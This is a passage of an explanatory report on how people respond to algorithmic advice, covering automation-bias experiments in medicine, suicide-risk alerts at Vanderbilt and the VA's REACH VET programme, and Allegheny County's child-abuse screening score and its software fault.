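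Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviewed the research on doctors who use AI and concluded that the evidence of harm from over-reliance comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, including the mammography experiment and the 2025 trial. The evidence of benefit in some detection tasks is stronger. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. This result is compatible with the mammography experiment because, as in the cockpit, people can follow a system's mistakes and still gain more from its correct output.

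### Moving towards a number

A reviewer can move her own estimate part of the way towards a number, whereas she can only accept or reject a label. A pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured both kinds of influence. In it, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an estimate from a working AI on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

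To measure automation bias, the researchers turned the percentages into yes-or-no answers. A common DNA test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so an estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. This corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times. Those 38 cases give the harmful reversal rate of 7 percent of all estimates. Because the total includes estimates where the AI was right, this rate is lower than the share of wrong advice that misled an expert who had been right. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

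To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how much each number contributed to the final estimate. The expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Suppose the AI's estimate is 10 percent. An expert who had said 35 percent would end up at roughly

0.55 × 35 + 0.44 × 10 = 24 percent

and cross the line. An expert who had said 60 percent would end up at about 37 percent, a much larger shift, and stay on the same side. Anchoring changes decisions mainly in cases near the threshold.

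A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, and the experts' average error fell when they had the AI's estimates. Without the countdown, it fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less strongly, when their own was closer to the truth.

Experts made 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but their final estimates in those cases were less accurate under time pressure. They were wrong by 27.8 points on average with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight experts gave the AI across all the images also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. Nineteen cases in each condition is a small sample, and a countdown on each image is not the same as a long queue.

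It is unclear whether people would handle a wrong label better if they could see how sure the software was. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, suggests showing the probability of each output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that this would help. In its experiment, 94 radiographers and students looked at X-rays of arms and hands, then saw an AI's yes-or-no diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally made people more accurate, but not when it was wrong. A percentage can warn people about a wrong diagnosis only if it tends to be lower when the diagnosis is wrong, and a poor model may give high percentages even when it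 is wrong.

A separate check on the advice looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested all these additions together, so the numeric rating may not explain the whole difference.

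### Right advice that people reject

The clinicians who accepted half of the wrong recommendations also rejected about one in six of the right ones. When the suggested grade was right, the radiologists gave a different one 18 to 20 percent of the time. Experiments designed to find automation bias tend to mention such rejections only in passing or not at all.

Dietvorst and colleagues directly studied whether people reject a model's forecasts. Participants watched numeric forecasts being made by a statistical model, by a person, by both or by neither. They then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's future forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human, and they gave up money as a result. This single choice covered all the later forecasts, so it is closer to a manager's decision to adopt a tool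 than to a reviewer's decision about one case.

Kahn and colleagues measured, case by case, both rejection of advice and over-reliance on it. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify military targets, gave them advice as labels from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets' judgement was less distorted, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to the level it warranted.

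Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they had also volunteered for the survey and differed from the public in other ways.

Rejecting right advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

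Doctors can also fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. The averages don't show whether the doctors saw right answers and dismissed them or never got them from the model, two problems that would need different remedies.

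### Why the results differ

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an annotation experiment that is the largest of these studies and the most helpful for understanding why people miss errors. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures but presented them as extracted by an AI. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

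People caught 82 percent of typos in numbers, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31 percent of the errors that could be seen only by applying the accounting rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of people accepted it. The same person can therefore do well or badly depending on the kind of mistake the software makes. A reviewer may spot an impossible date of birth in a file but have no way to tell that a model's risk score for a family is wrong.

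Making rejection more work had a smaller effect. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the rest, but after adjusting for other differences between participants, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. A service that demands a written reason for every override, but not for every agreement, should expect reviewers to accept more wrong scores and reject fewer right ones.

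A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying. Showing people three wrong figures first, instead of three right ones, did not make them noticeably more careful with the rest. This weakens the suspicion that ten right suggestions made the radiologists less careful, though three may be too few to have that effect.

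Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. When a suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still misgraded over half of the images. In the pathology experiment, people with longer careers gave the AI's estimate less weight, which limits the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from paid online workers doing tasks they had no stake in, and that studies of experts doing their usual work found much less of it or none. The radiologists are a clear exception, since grading mammograms is their usual work.

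Pathologists who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt sure after seeing the AI's number relied on it more. An auditor therefore can't treat confidence in a final decision as a sign that the reviewer reached it independently.

People who disliked AI did better in the annotation experiment because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it usually would. In a service where the software is right 95 percent of the time, the same attitude could do more harm than good.

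The share of wrong advice affects both how people behave and how many chances they have to make each kind of error. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. To see the effect on chances for error, suppose clinicians accept 50 percent of wrong recommendations and reject 16.5 percent of right ones, as in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, they will follow 25 wrong ones and reject about 157 right ones. The two errors would be equally common if about a quarter of the advice were wrong. In practice, people would probably check less if only 5 percent of the advice were wrong, so they would follow more of the wrong advice and reject less of the right advice. Even so, rejecting right advice could be the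 more common error in a service with accurate software, although experiments with a lot of wrong advice make over-reliance look like the main problem.

| Experiment | What people saw | How much was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit (Skitka) | A prompt to act, or no prompt | 12 of 100 events |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | A category label | 12 of 40 suggestions |
| Tumour cells (Rosbach and colleagues) | A numeric estimate | Large errors in about half the images |
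| X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | A yes-or-no label with a percentage | 9 of 21 examinations |
| Emissions tables (Beck and colleagues) | A figure to check against a table | 4 of 7 scored figures |
| Written cases (Choudhury and colleagues) | Text | 11 of 21 recommendations |

Of these experiments, only the tumour-cell one measured how far people moved their own numeric estimates towards the software's. The emissions figures were also numbers, but people could check them against the table in front of them, whereas nobody can look up a patient's chance of attempting suicide next year. The rates at which people followed wrong labels or text are therefore a poor guide to how often a risk score will change a decision.

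The experiments also gave people a smaller share of wrong advice than a service that looks for rare harms may give. The highest share was seven in ten suggestions, for participants in the annotation experiment who began with three wrong figures. When a clinic screens for suicide attempts, 19 of every 20 flags may be false alarms, and clinicians who see them all day have good reason to stop looking at them.

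## Responding to suicide-risk alerts that are mostly false alarms

Hospitals use suicide-risk models even though almost none of the people they flag will attempt suicide during the period the prediction covers. Researchers disagree about whether the models are accurate enough to use at all. They have less evidence on what clinicians do with the alerts. The two best-documented cases are a randomised trial in neurology clinics and a national programme for American veterans.

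### How accurate the models are

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies containing 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies that followed groups of patients over time had base rates of 0.7 percent a year for suicide and 2.1 percent for self-harm. From those rates, Spittal and colleagues calculated a PPV of 6 percent for suicide and 16 or 17 percent for self-harm, depending on the study design.

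These figures depend heavily on which patients a hospital scores. The table shows the same team's estimates for a model with a positive likelihood ratio of 10, which is slightly better than the pooled results.

| What the model predicts, and for whom | Base rate over a year | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
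| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm, after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The PPVs in the bottom rows look high enough to act on because they cover a whole year, but staff about to discharge a patient need to know the risk over the next few weeks. Spittal and colleagues put the rate of self-harm in the four weeks after psychiatric discharge at 2.1 percent. At that rate, the PPV would fall from 41 to about 18 percent. The PPV for suicide over a short period can be much lower. One of the largest studies in their review predicted suicide deaths within 90 days of a mental health visit and had a PPV of 0.3 percent, or more than 300 false flags for each true one.

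In studies that followed patients over time, the models also missed more than half of later cases, with a sensitivity of about 45 percent. Sensitivity was 82 percent in studies that compared known self-harm cases with selected controls, but that design tends to exaggerate accuracy.

Spittal and colleagues found the models no more accurate than the older risk questionnaires, which many clinical guidelines already advise against using. They want hospitals to give everyone who comes in after self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risk factors that can change, and follow-up care that has been shown to work, rather than use scores to screen patients or allocate care.

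A month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models. Researchers had tested only 14 of them on new groups of patients, and five of those did well. One, OxMIS, predicts suicide within a year among people with severe mental illness. The other four, known as the Simon models, predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a medical visit. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue that blanket criticism of suicide prediction goes against the evidence.

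The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they judge the models by different standards. Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked at ranking and calibration. They measured ranking as the chance that a person who later self-harms or dies by suicide has a higher score than a person who doesn't. The median was 0.81 when researchers tested models on new patients. Spittal and colleagues looked at the share of flags that are correct at a given threshold. A model can do well by the first standard and badly by the second. If it flags 200 people, giving each a 0.5 percent risk, and one of them dies by suicide, the predicted risk matches the actual rate, but 199 of the 200 flags are false alarms.

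The favourable verdict is also based on little evidence at low risk of bias. Only two of the 29 tests on new patients met that standard, and both were tests of OxMIS. The Simon models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to four-fold for patients above the 99.5th percentile, so a hospital that flags only its highest scores would be relying on the models where their probabilities are least accurate.

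### A pop-up and an icon in neurology clinics

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way an alert appears changes what clinicians do. They ran the trial for six months in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Some neurological patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked about it.

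When a patient checked in, software estimated the probability of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In one group, a window popped up on the clinician's screen and an icon appeared in the patient's summary panel. In the other group, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over it. The hospital's ethics board waived patient consent, partly because asking for it could have prompted the conversation the researchers wanted to measure.

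The software flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8 percent, and 71 clinicians took part.

| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented the screening | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Share of decisions to screen that led to a documented screening | 52% | 92% |

Both groups could get the same information, so the large gap comes from whether clinicians had to look for it. A passive icon may still suit a clinician who already wants to know a patient's risk, but it is a poor way to draw attention to a patient nobody was worried about.

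In the pop-up group, 58 decisions to screen have no matching assessment in the patient's notes. The clinicians may have asked about suicide and not written it down, or clicked the option and never asked. Anyone evaluating such an alert should count documented assessments as well as clicks. Judged by documented assessments alone, the pop-up still did about six times as well as the icon.

A year earlier, with no alert, clinicians had documented a suicide-risk assessment in 8 percent of visits by patients with similar scores. The pop-up group's 22 percent looks like a real improvement, although the researchers did not randomise this comparison. The icon group's 4 percent probably doesn't reflect a decline, because the trial counted only assessments by clinicians who had clicked to screen, whereas the previous year's figure included any assessment found in the notes.

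The trial can't show whether the extra screening prevented any harm. In the 30 days after the visits, neither group's records contained any suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits. The trial was also far too small to detect a difference in these outcomes, and it had no randomised group without an alert.

The lack of events also raises doubts about the scores. The average predicted risk was 3.4 percent in the pop-up group and 3.3 percent in the icon group. If those probabilities had been accurate, the 561 patients should have made about

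267 × 0.034 + 294 × 0.033 = 19 attempts

within 30 days. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 19 to zero. Screening can't explain it either, since the icon group alone should have had nearly ten attempts and its clinicians hardly screened anyone. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals, whose records the researchers might not have seen. The scores may also have been much too high for neurology patients. Walsh and colleagues cite a 2017 paper for their model, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that the model in that paper was extremely poorly calibrated in two later tests, though adjusting its scores helped in one of them. If the true risk was well below 2 percent, the clinicians who declined to screen had a better case than the number suggested.

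### A monthly list for veterans

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has scored patients' records every month through its REACH VET programme, rather than alerting clinicians during appointments. The programme flags the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest scores at each facility. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, it flagged about 6,800 people a month in 2021, which is an average of roughly 48 at each of the 141 facilities.

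A coordinator at each facility opens the list on a dashboard, works out which clinician should handle each case, contacts that clinician and records the contact. The clinician must then re-evaluate the veteran's care, consider improvements such as a safety plan or closer monitoring of stressful events, contact the veteran and document the work. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes the calls as unscripted. Staff tell veterans that they have been identified as at elevated risk, offer help and ask what they think.

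In a set of slides, McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports how often staff completed each step.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
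| Share of contact attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

The flags that staff responded to had a very low positive predictive value (PPV). In McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues' (2021) *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, or about one in 360. The rate was almost the same when the researchers applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before anyone acted on its scores. Of the 36,602 veterans in the top 0.1 percent, 92 died by suicide within six months. The low PPV was therefore probably not due to the programme preventing deaths.

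The programme's effect was hard to measure because people often enter the top tier during a crisis and would improve somewhat without help. To estimate the effect of being flagged, McCarthy and colleagues first measured how flagged veterans' outcomes changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. They subtracted the change among veterans just below the threshold, then subtracted the same difference calculated for the years before the programme.

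By this method, the programme was associated with more completed appointments, more new safety plans and fewer psychiatric admissions. It was also associated with a fall of 5 percentage points in the probability of a documented suicide attempt. The fall was 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, so its size is uncertain. Veterans in closer contact with the VA may be more likely to have an attempt recorded, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

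Neither evaluation found an effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) reports a hazard ratio for suicide of 0.92 at 24 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.24. The ratio compares the rate of death with the rate expected without the programme, so the programme could have cut suicides among flagged veterans by up to about a third or raised them by up to about a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference over a year.

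Ronald Kessler, who helped build the model, told Government Executive that the top 0.1 percent of patients by predicted risk account for 2 to 3 percent of suicides among VA patients. Even if staff saved every flagged veteran, at least 97 percent of the deaths would still occur, so a clinician who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would be making a serious mistake.

In June 2025 the VA replaced the model covered by these evaluations with REACH VET 2.0. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that in 2024 The Fuller Project's reporters found the old model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to any group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which are both linked to suicide among women veterans. A clinician who knew about these gaps had good reason to worry about some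 women the model hadn't flagged. The new version includes both factors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says it uses 650 predictors, up from 61, and identifies more cases. The mortality studies cover only the old version, so they can't show whether better predictions will save lives.

### Why clinicians stop responding

Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts as their number and the share of false alarms grow. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians chose not to screen after 58 percent of pop-ups and 96 percent of icons. These figures alone don't establish alert fatigue, because they don't show whether the dismissal rate rose over time.

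The trial gives some reason to doubt that this alert wore clinicians out. Its 289 pop-ups were spread among 71 clinicians over six months, or about four each. Clinicians may instead have been tired of the other alerts in the hospital's software, or they may have judged from the start that a suicide assessment was a poor use of a short neurology appointment. To tell these explanations apart, a hospital would have to check whether the same clinicians respond less to similar patients as alerts accumulate.

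Walsh and colleagues name fatigue as a particular drawback of pop-ups. They also cite research in which clinicians preferred passive displays even while admitting that they might miss them. The trouble is that each team adding a pop-up sees only its own alert. An alert on 8 percent of visits seems modest. If a hospital added ten of them for ten unrelated harms, the share of visits with at least one pop-up would be

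1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57 percent

and clinicians would have little chance of giving each one proper thought. A hospital therefore needs someone to manage the total number of alerts, with the authority to remove old ones.

More than 99 percent of REACH VET's flags were false alarms if the outcome is suicide within six months, yet the share that led to a review of care rose from 46 to 99 percent in four and a half years. This complicates the usual account of alert fatigue, since a low PPV alone evidently doesn't make people stop responding. The VA assigned the work to named staff, spread it over a month and tracked whether they completed it, whereas the Vanderbilt pop-up competed for clinicians' attention during visits about something else.

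High completion rates show that staff filled in the required notes, but not how carefully they considered each veteran. Some VA suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it harder to pursue veterans who didn't respond. Staff under that pressure can complete every required step and still spend too little time on a difficult case.

### Telling a reasonable dismissal from neglect

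Clinicians can have good reasons to dismiss a flag with a low PPV. The patient may have had a full assessment two days earlier, or a psychiatrist may already be treating her. The flag may be based on an accidental overdose. Or the clinician may have nothing useful to offer and a more urgent problem to deal with. In each case the clinician has considered the flag and decided that acting on it would do too little good to be worthwhile. A negligent clinician would click the same button, but would do so regardless of the score or the patient's circumstances.

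Outcomes can't show whether a clinician reviews flags carefully or dismisses them unread. If suicide follows one flag in 360, a clinician who dismisses every flag will be right more than 99 percent of the time and will hardly ever learn that she was wrong. The 84 deaths in the VA study came from 16 months of flags at 141 facilities, so an average facility would see about one death every two years.

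A stated reason is more useful, provided someone can check it. Vanderbilt's clinicians could type comments into the alert, but they did so in only 27 of the 289 pop-up visits. In most comments across the two groups, clinicians recorded whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In only four did they write that the alert was inappropriate for the patient. The reason is unknown for most of the 168 pop-ups that didn't lead to screening.

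"The patient denied suicidal thoughts" sounds like an excellent reason, but it is weaker than it sounds. McCarthy reports that 72 percent of suicides among VA patients who answered a standard questionnaire item about such thoughts were among those who had screened negative. The odds of suicide after a negative answer are

odds before × (0.72 ÷ share of survivors who screened negative)

Since that share can't exceed 1, a negative answer can lower the odds by at most 28 percent. If the same were true of suicide attempts, a patient with the pop-up group's average score of 3.4 percent would still have a risk of about 2.5 percent after saying no, which is above the alert's threshold. A skilled interview should reveal more than a single question on a form does, but a clinician who dismisses a flag only because the patient said no gives that answer too much weight.

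*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a planned trial in three large health systems. Under their usual procedure, an assessment may stop when a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. The trial will add a risk model to that procedure and may show whether a risk score leads clinicians to keep asking after a denial.

A hospital can look for patterns in the alerts clinicians dismiss before it knows patients' outcomes. Suppose two clinicians, Dana and Evan, each receive 100 alerts and dismiss 60. Half of each clinician's alerts concern patients assessed in the past week, and half arrive late in the day.

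| Alerts dismissed | Dana | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient assessed in the past week (50 alerts) | 45 | 30 |
| Patient not assessed recently (50 alerts) | 15 | 30 |
| First half of the day (50 alerts) | 30 | 15 |
| Second half of the day (50 alerts) | 30 | 45 |

Unlike Dana, whose dismissals depend on the patient, Evan dismisses alerts depending on the time of day. He may be a good clinician in the morning, so he probably needs fewer alerts or more time rather than another training course. The hospital should first check whether his afternoon patients differ in a way that would justify his decisions.

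It should also check the dismissals. A second clinician could contact a random sample of patients soon after the first one dismissed their flags, and an equal number whose flags the first clinician acted on. If the patients whose flags were dismissed are just as likely to have suicidal thoughts or need a safety plan, the first clinician wasn't distinguishing between the two groups. If hardly anyone in either group needs help, the threshold is too low. This check needs far fewer patients than a count of deaths, since at the VA's rate only about three suicides would follow 1,000 dismissed flags.

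If the second clinician agrees with Dana's dismissals, the hospital could also change the software to stop sending alerts about patients whom someone has assessed in the past week. That would have removed 45 of the 60 alerts she dismissed, but also five that she acted on.

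## Screening child-abuse reports with a score in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child neglect the county should investigate. They make more than 80 of these decisions a day, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them. Unlike clinicians who get occasional suicide-risk alerts, screeners have to decide about every report, whatever its score. They read the allegations and the family's records before they run the scoring software, which for more than two years often showed the wrong score.

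### How the tool works now

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. It uses records of the household's contact with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services, but not race (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The tool converts each child's probability to a rank from 1 to 20 and uses only the highest rank in the household. State law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse, so the score affects only other reports, which mainly concern neglect.

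Some scores also set a default screening decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the current rules in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

| Report | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Don't investigate |
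| Any other | The number | None |

Staff need a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. The county introduced the low-risk default in November 2018, when it covered about 4 percent of reports, and widened it a year later. Screeners see a label instead of the number, so they can't tell whether a high-risk report scored 18 or 20.

Supervisors regularly override the defaults. Staff overrode the high-risk default 39 percent of the time according to the county's figures, and about a quarter of the time according to a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues.

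The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, though Allegheny County's website describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" in that time. Some children suffer harm that nobody discovers, and courts sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home. The score therefore partly predicts what the child-protection system will do. The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly sway a decision to remove a child, but it can still affect removals by influencing which families are investigated.

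### What the software got wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a software fault that usually made the score too low. Some database queries about a family's history wrongly returned zero, as if the family had no such history. The researchers recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by the same team of Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reworks the analysis with stronger statistical methods and gives counts for 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. The score screeners saw was correct for 22 percent of these reports, too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent. By the recalculated scores, 2,849 reports should have carried a high-risk flag, but 1,958 of them, or 69 percent, did not. Only 41 of the 932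 flags that screeners saw were wrong.

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports, which seems inconsistent with those counts. Most of the errors were small, though, and the score was off by more than five points in only 10 percent of cases.

After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 77 percent of reports whose correct score called for a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. The share of investigations that led to services or to reopening an old case rose from 25 to 33 percent. These are before-and-after comparisons, but the earlier study found that the investigation rate for high-risk reports jumped in the month of the launch, and the later one found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016.

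De-Arteaga and colleagues then looked at how often staff followed the flag. Staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. This suggests that staff could tell wrong flags from right ones, but the evidence is weak. If the 57 percent comes from about 41 reports, its 95 percent margin of error is about 15 points, so the true figure could be from 42 to 72 percent, a range that includes the 66 percent for all flagged reports.

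Wrong flags can influence staff even if staff follow them less often than right ones. To check for this, the later version compared mistakenly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag. The p-value of 0.02 was above the researchers' cutoff of 0.01, but investigations that followed mistaken flags were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias here. Some screeners may also have doubted the flag but decided that asking a supervisor to overrule it wasn't worth the trouble.

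The evidence on scores that were too low covers thousands of reports and is much stronger. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15 percent in the second. When a report should have had a flag, staff investigated it at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared.

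### Whether screeners noticed the mistakes

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often identify wrong scores and override them. Much of the same evidence would also fit screeners who gave the score little weight. The fault changed the displayed score but not the family's records, and screeners had access to both. If they had ignored the score completely, their decisions would still have matched the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score summarises those records.

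Screeners probably didn't ignore the score completely, since their decisions changed after the launch. But the investigation rate for the highest-risk reports rose by 12 percentage points even though most of them had no flag. Fogliato and colleagues point out that many of these reports still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that introducing the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general.

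*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) gives a better idea of how much the score mattered. It analysed 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018, adjusting for the allegations, the family's characteristics and the supervisor. Each extra step on the displayed score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. When the displayed score was too low, the chance was 12 percentage points higher than when the same displayed score was correct. That difference is equivalent to about 11 steps on the 20-step scale, so screeners seem to have relied far more on other information than on the score.

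When a score was too high, screeners were only 4 percentage points less likely to investigate the report than when the score was correct. A screener can easily point to a worrying record that the score has missed, but if she doubts a high score, she has to satisfy herself that nothing is wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that staff would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger.

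Despite the fault, screeners still had the call itself, including details that no database holds, and the county's record system, which showed the history that the software had read as zero. Many screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed only a score, with no list of the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such a list might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to check the records.

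This was therefore an unusually easy error to correct. A missing family history is like the typos that people usually caught in the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues. If the inputs had been right but the model had weighted them wrongly, the records would not have revealed the error. The study also treats the recalculated score as correct, so it can't show whether screeners noticed when the model itself was wrong about a child.

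The results also call for caution because the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict them from the features of a case, so reports with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that screeners noticed. In addition, some mismatches arose because information changed after the call, for example when staff named a different person as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations produced some of those changes, a decision to investigate could have raised the "correct" score rather than the other way round. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have had little effect on scores.

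Screeners may have noticed problems in individual cases, but they didn't know that the software had a fault. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Staff investigated about 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, which was a warning sign. A manager who sees a figure like that should check the software's inputs before blaming staff for ignoring the scores.

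After the repair, decisions followed the displayed score more closely. Among reports about Black and White children, each one-step increase in the score was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.6 points during the fault. Screeners may have started relying on the score more, but the repaired score also matched the records better, so it would have tracked their decisions more closely even if nobody had looked at it. The county had also introduced a new version of the model in November 2018.

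### Experienced and newer screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova also compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, with 16 junior ones who started afterwards. Senior screeners investigated more reports at every score. The researchers estimated that a junior screener was about 10 percentage points less likely than a senior one to investigate a similar report with a score of 1, and about 4 points less likely at a score of 20.

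The gap narrows because junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. Each extra step in the score raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 points, compared with 0.8 points for senior screeners. This could mean that people who learned the job with the score rely on it more. The difference doesn't show which group made better decisions, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of whether a child had suffered maltreatment. Although the two groups' reports had similar scores, senior screeners may also have had harder cases, since supervisors said they sometimes gave complex ones to more experienced staff.

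There is little sign so far that screeners who have never worked without the score are worse at catching its errors, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had worried they might be. When an unflagged report's score was too low, junior screeners were 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct, and senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely.

### What screeners told researchers

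Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's screeners for a 2022 study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises. The screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how much weight it gave each item, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. Before the launch, the county had given staff a three-hour training session on how the model was built and how well it predicted.

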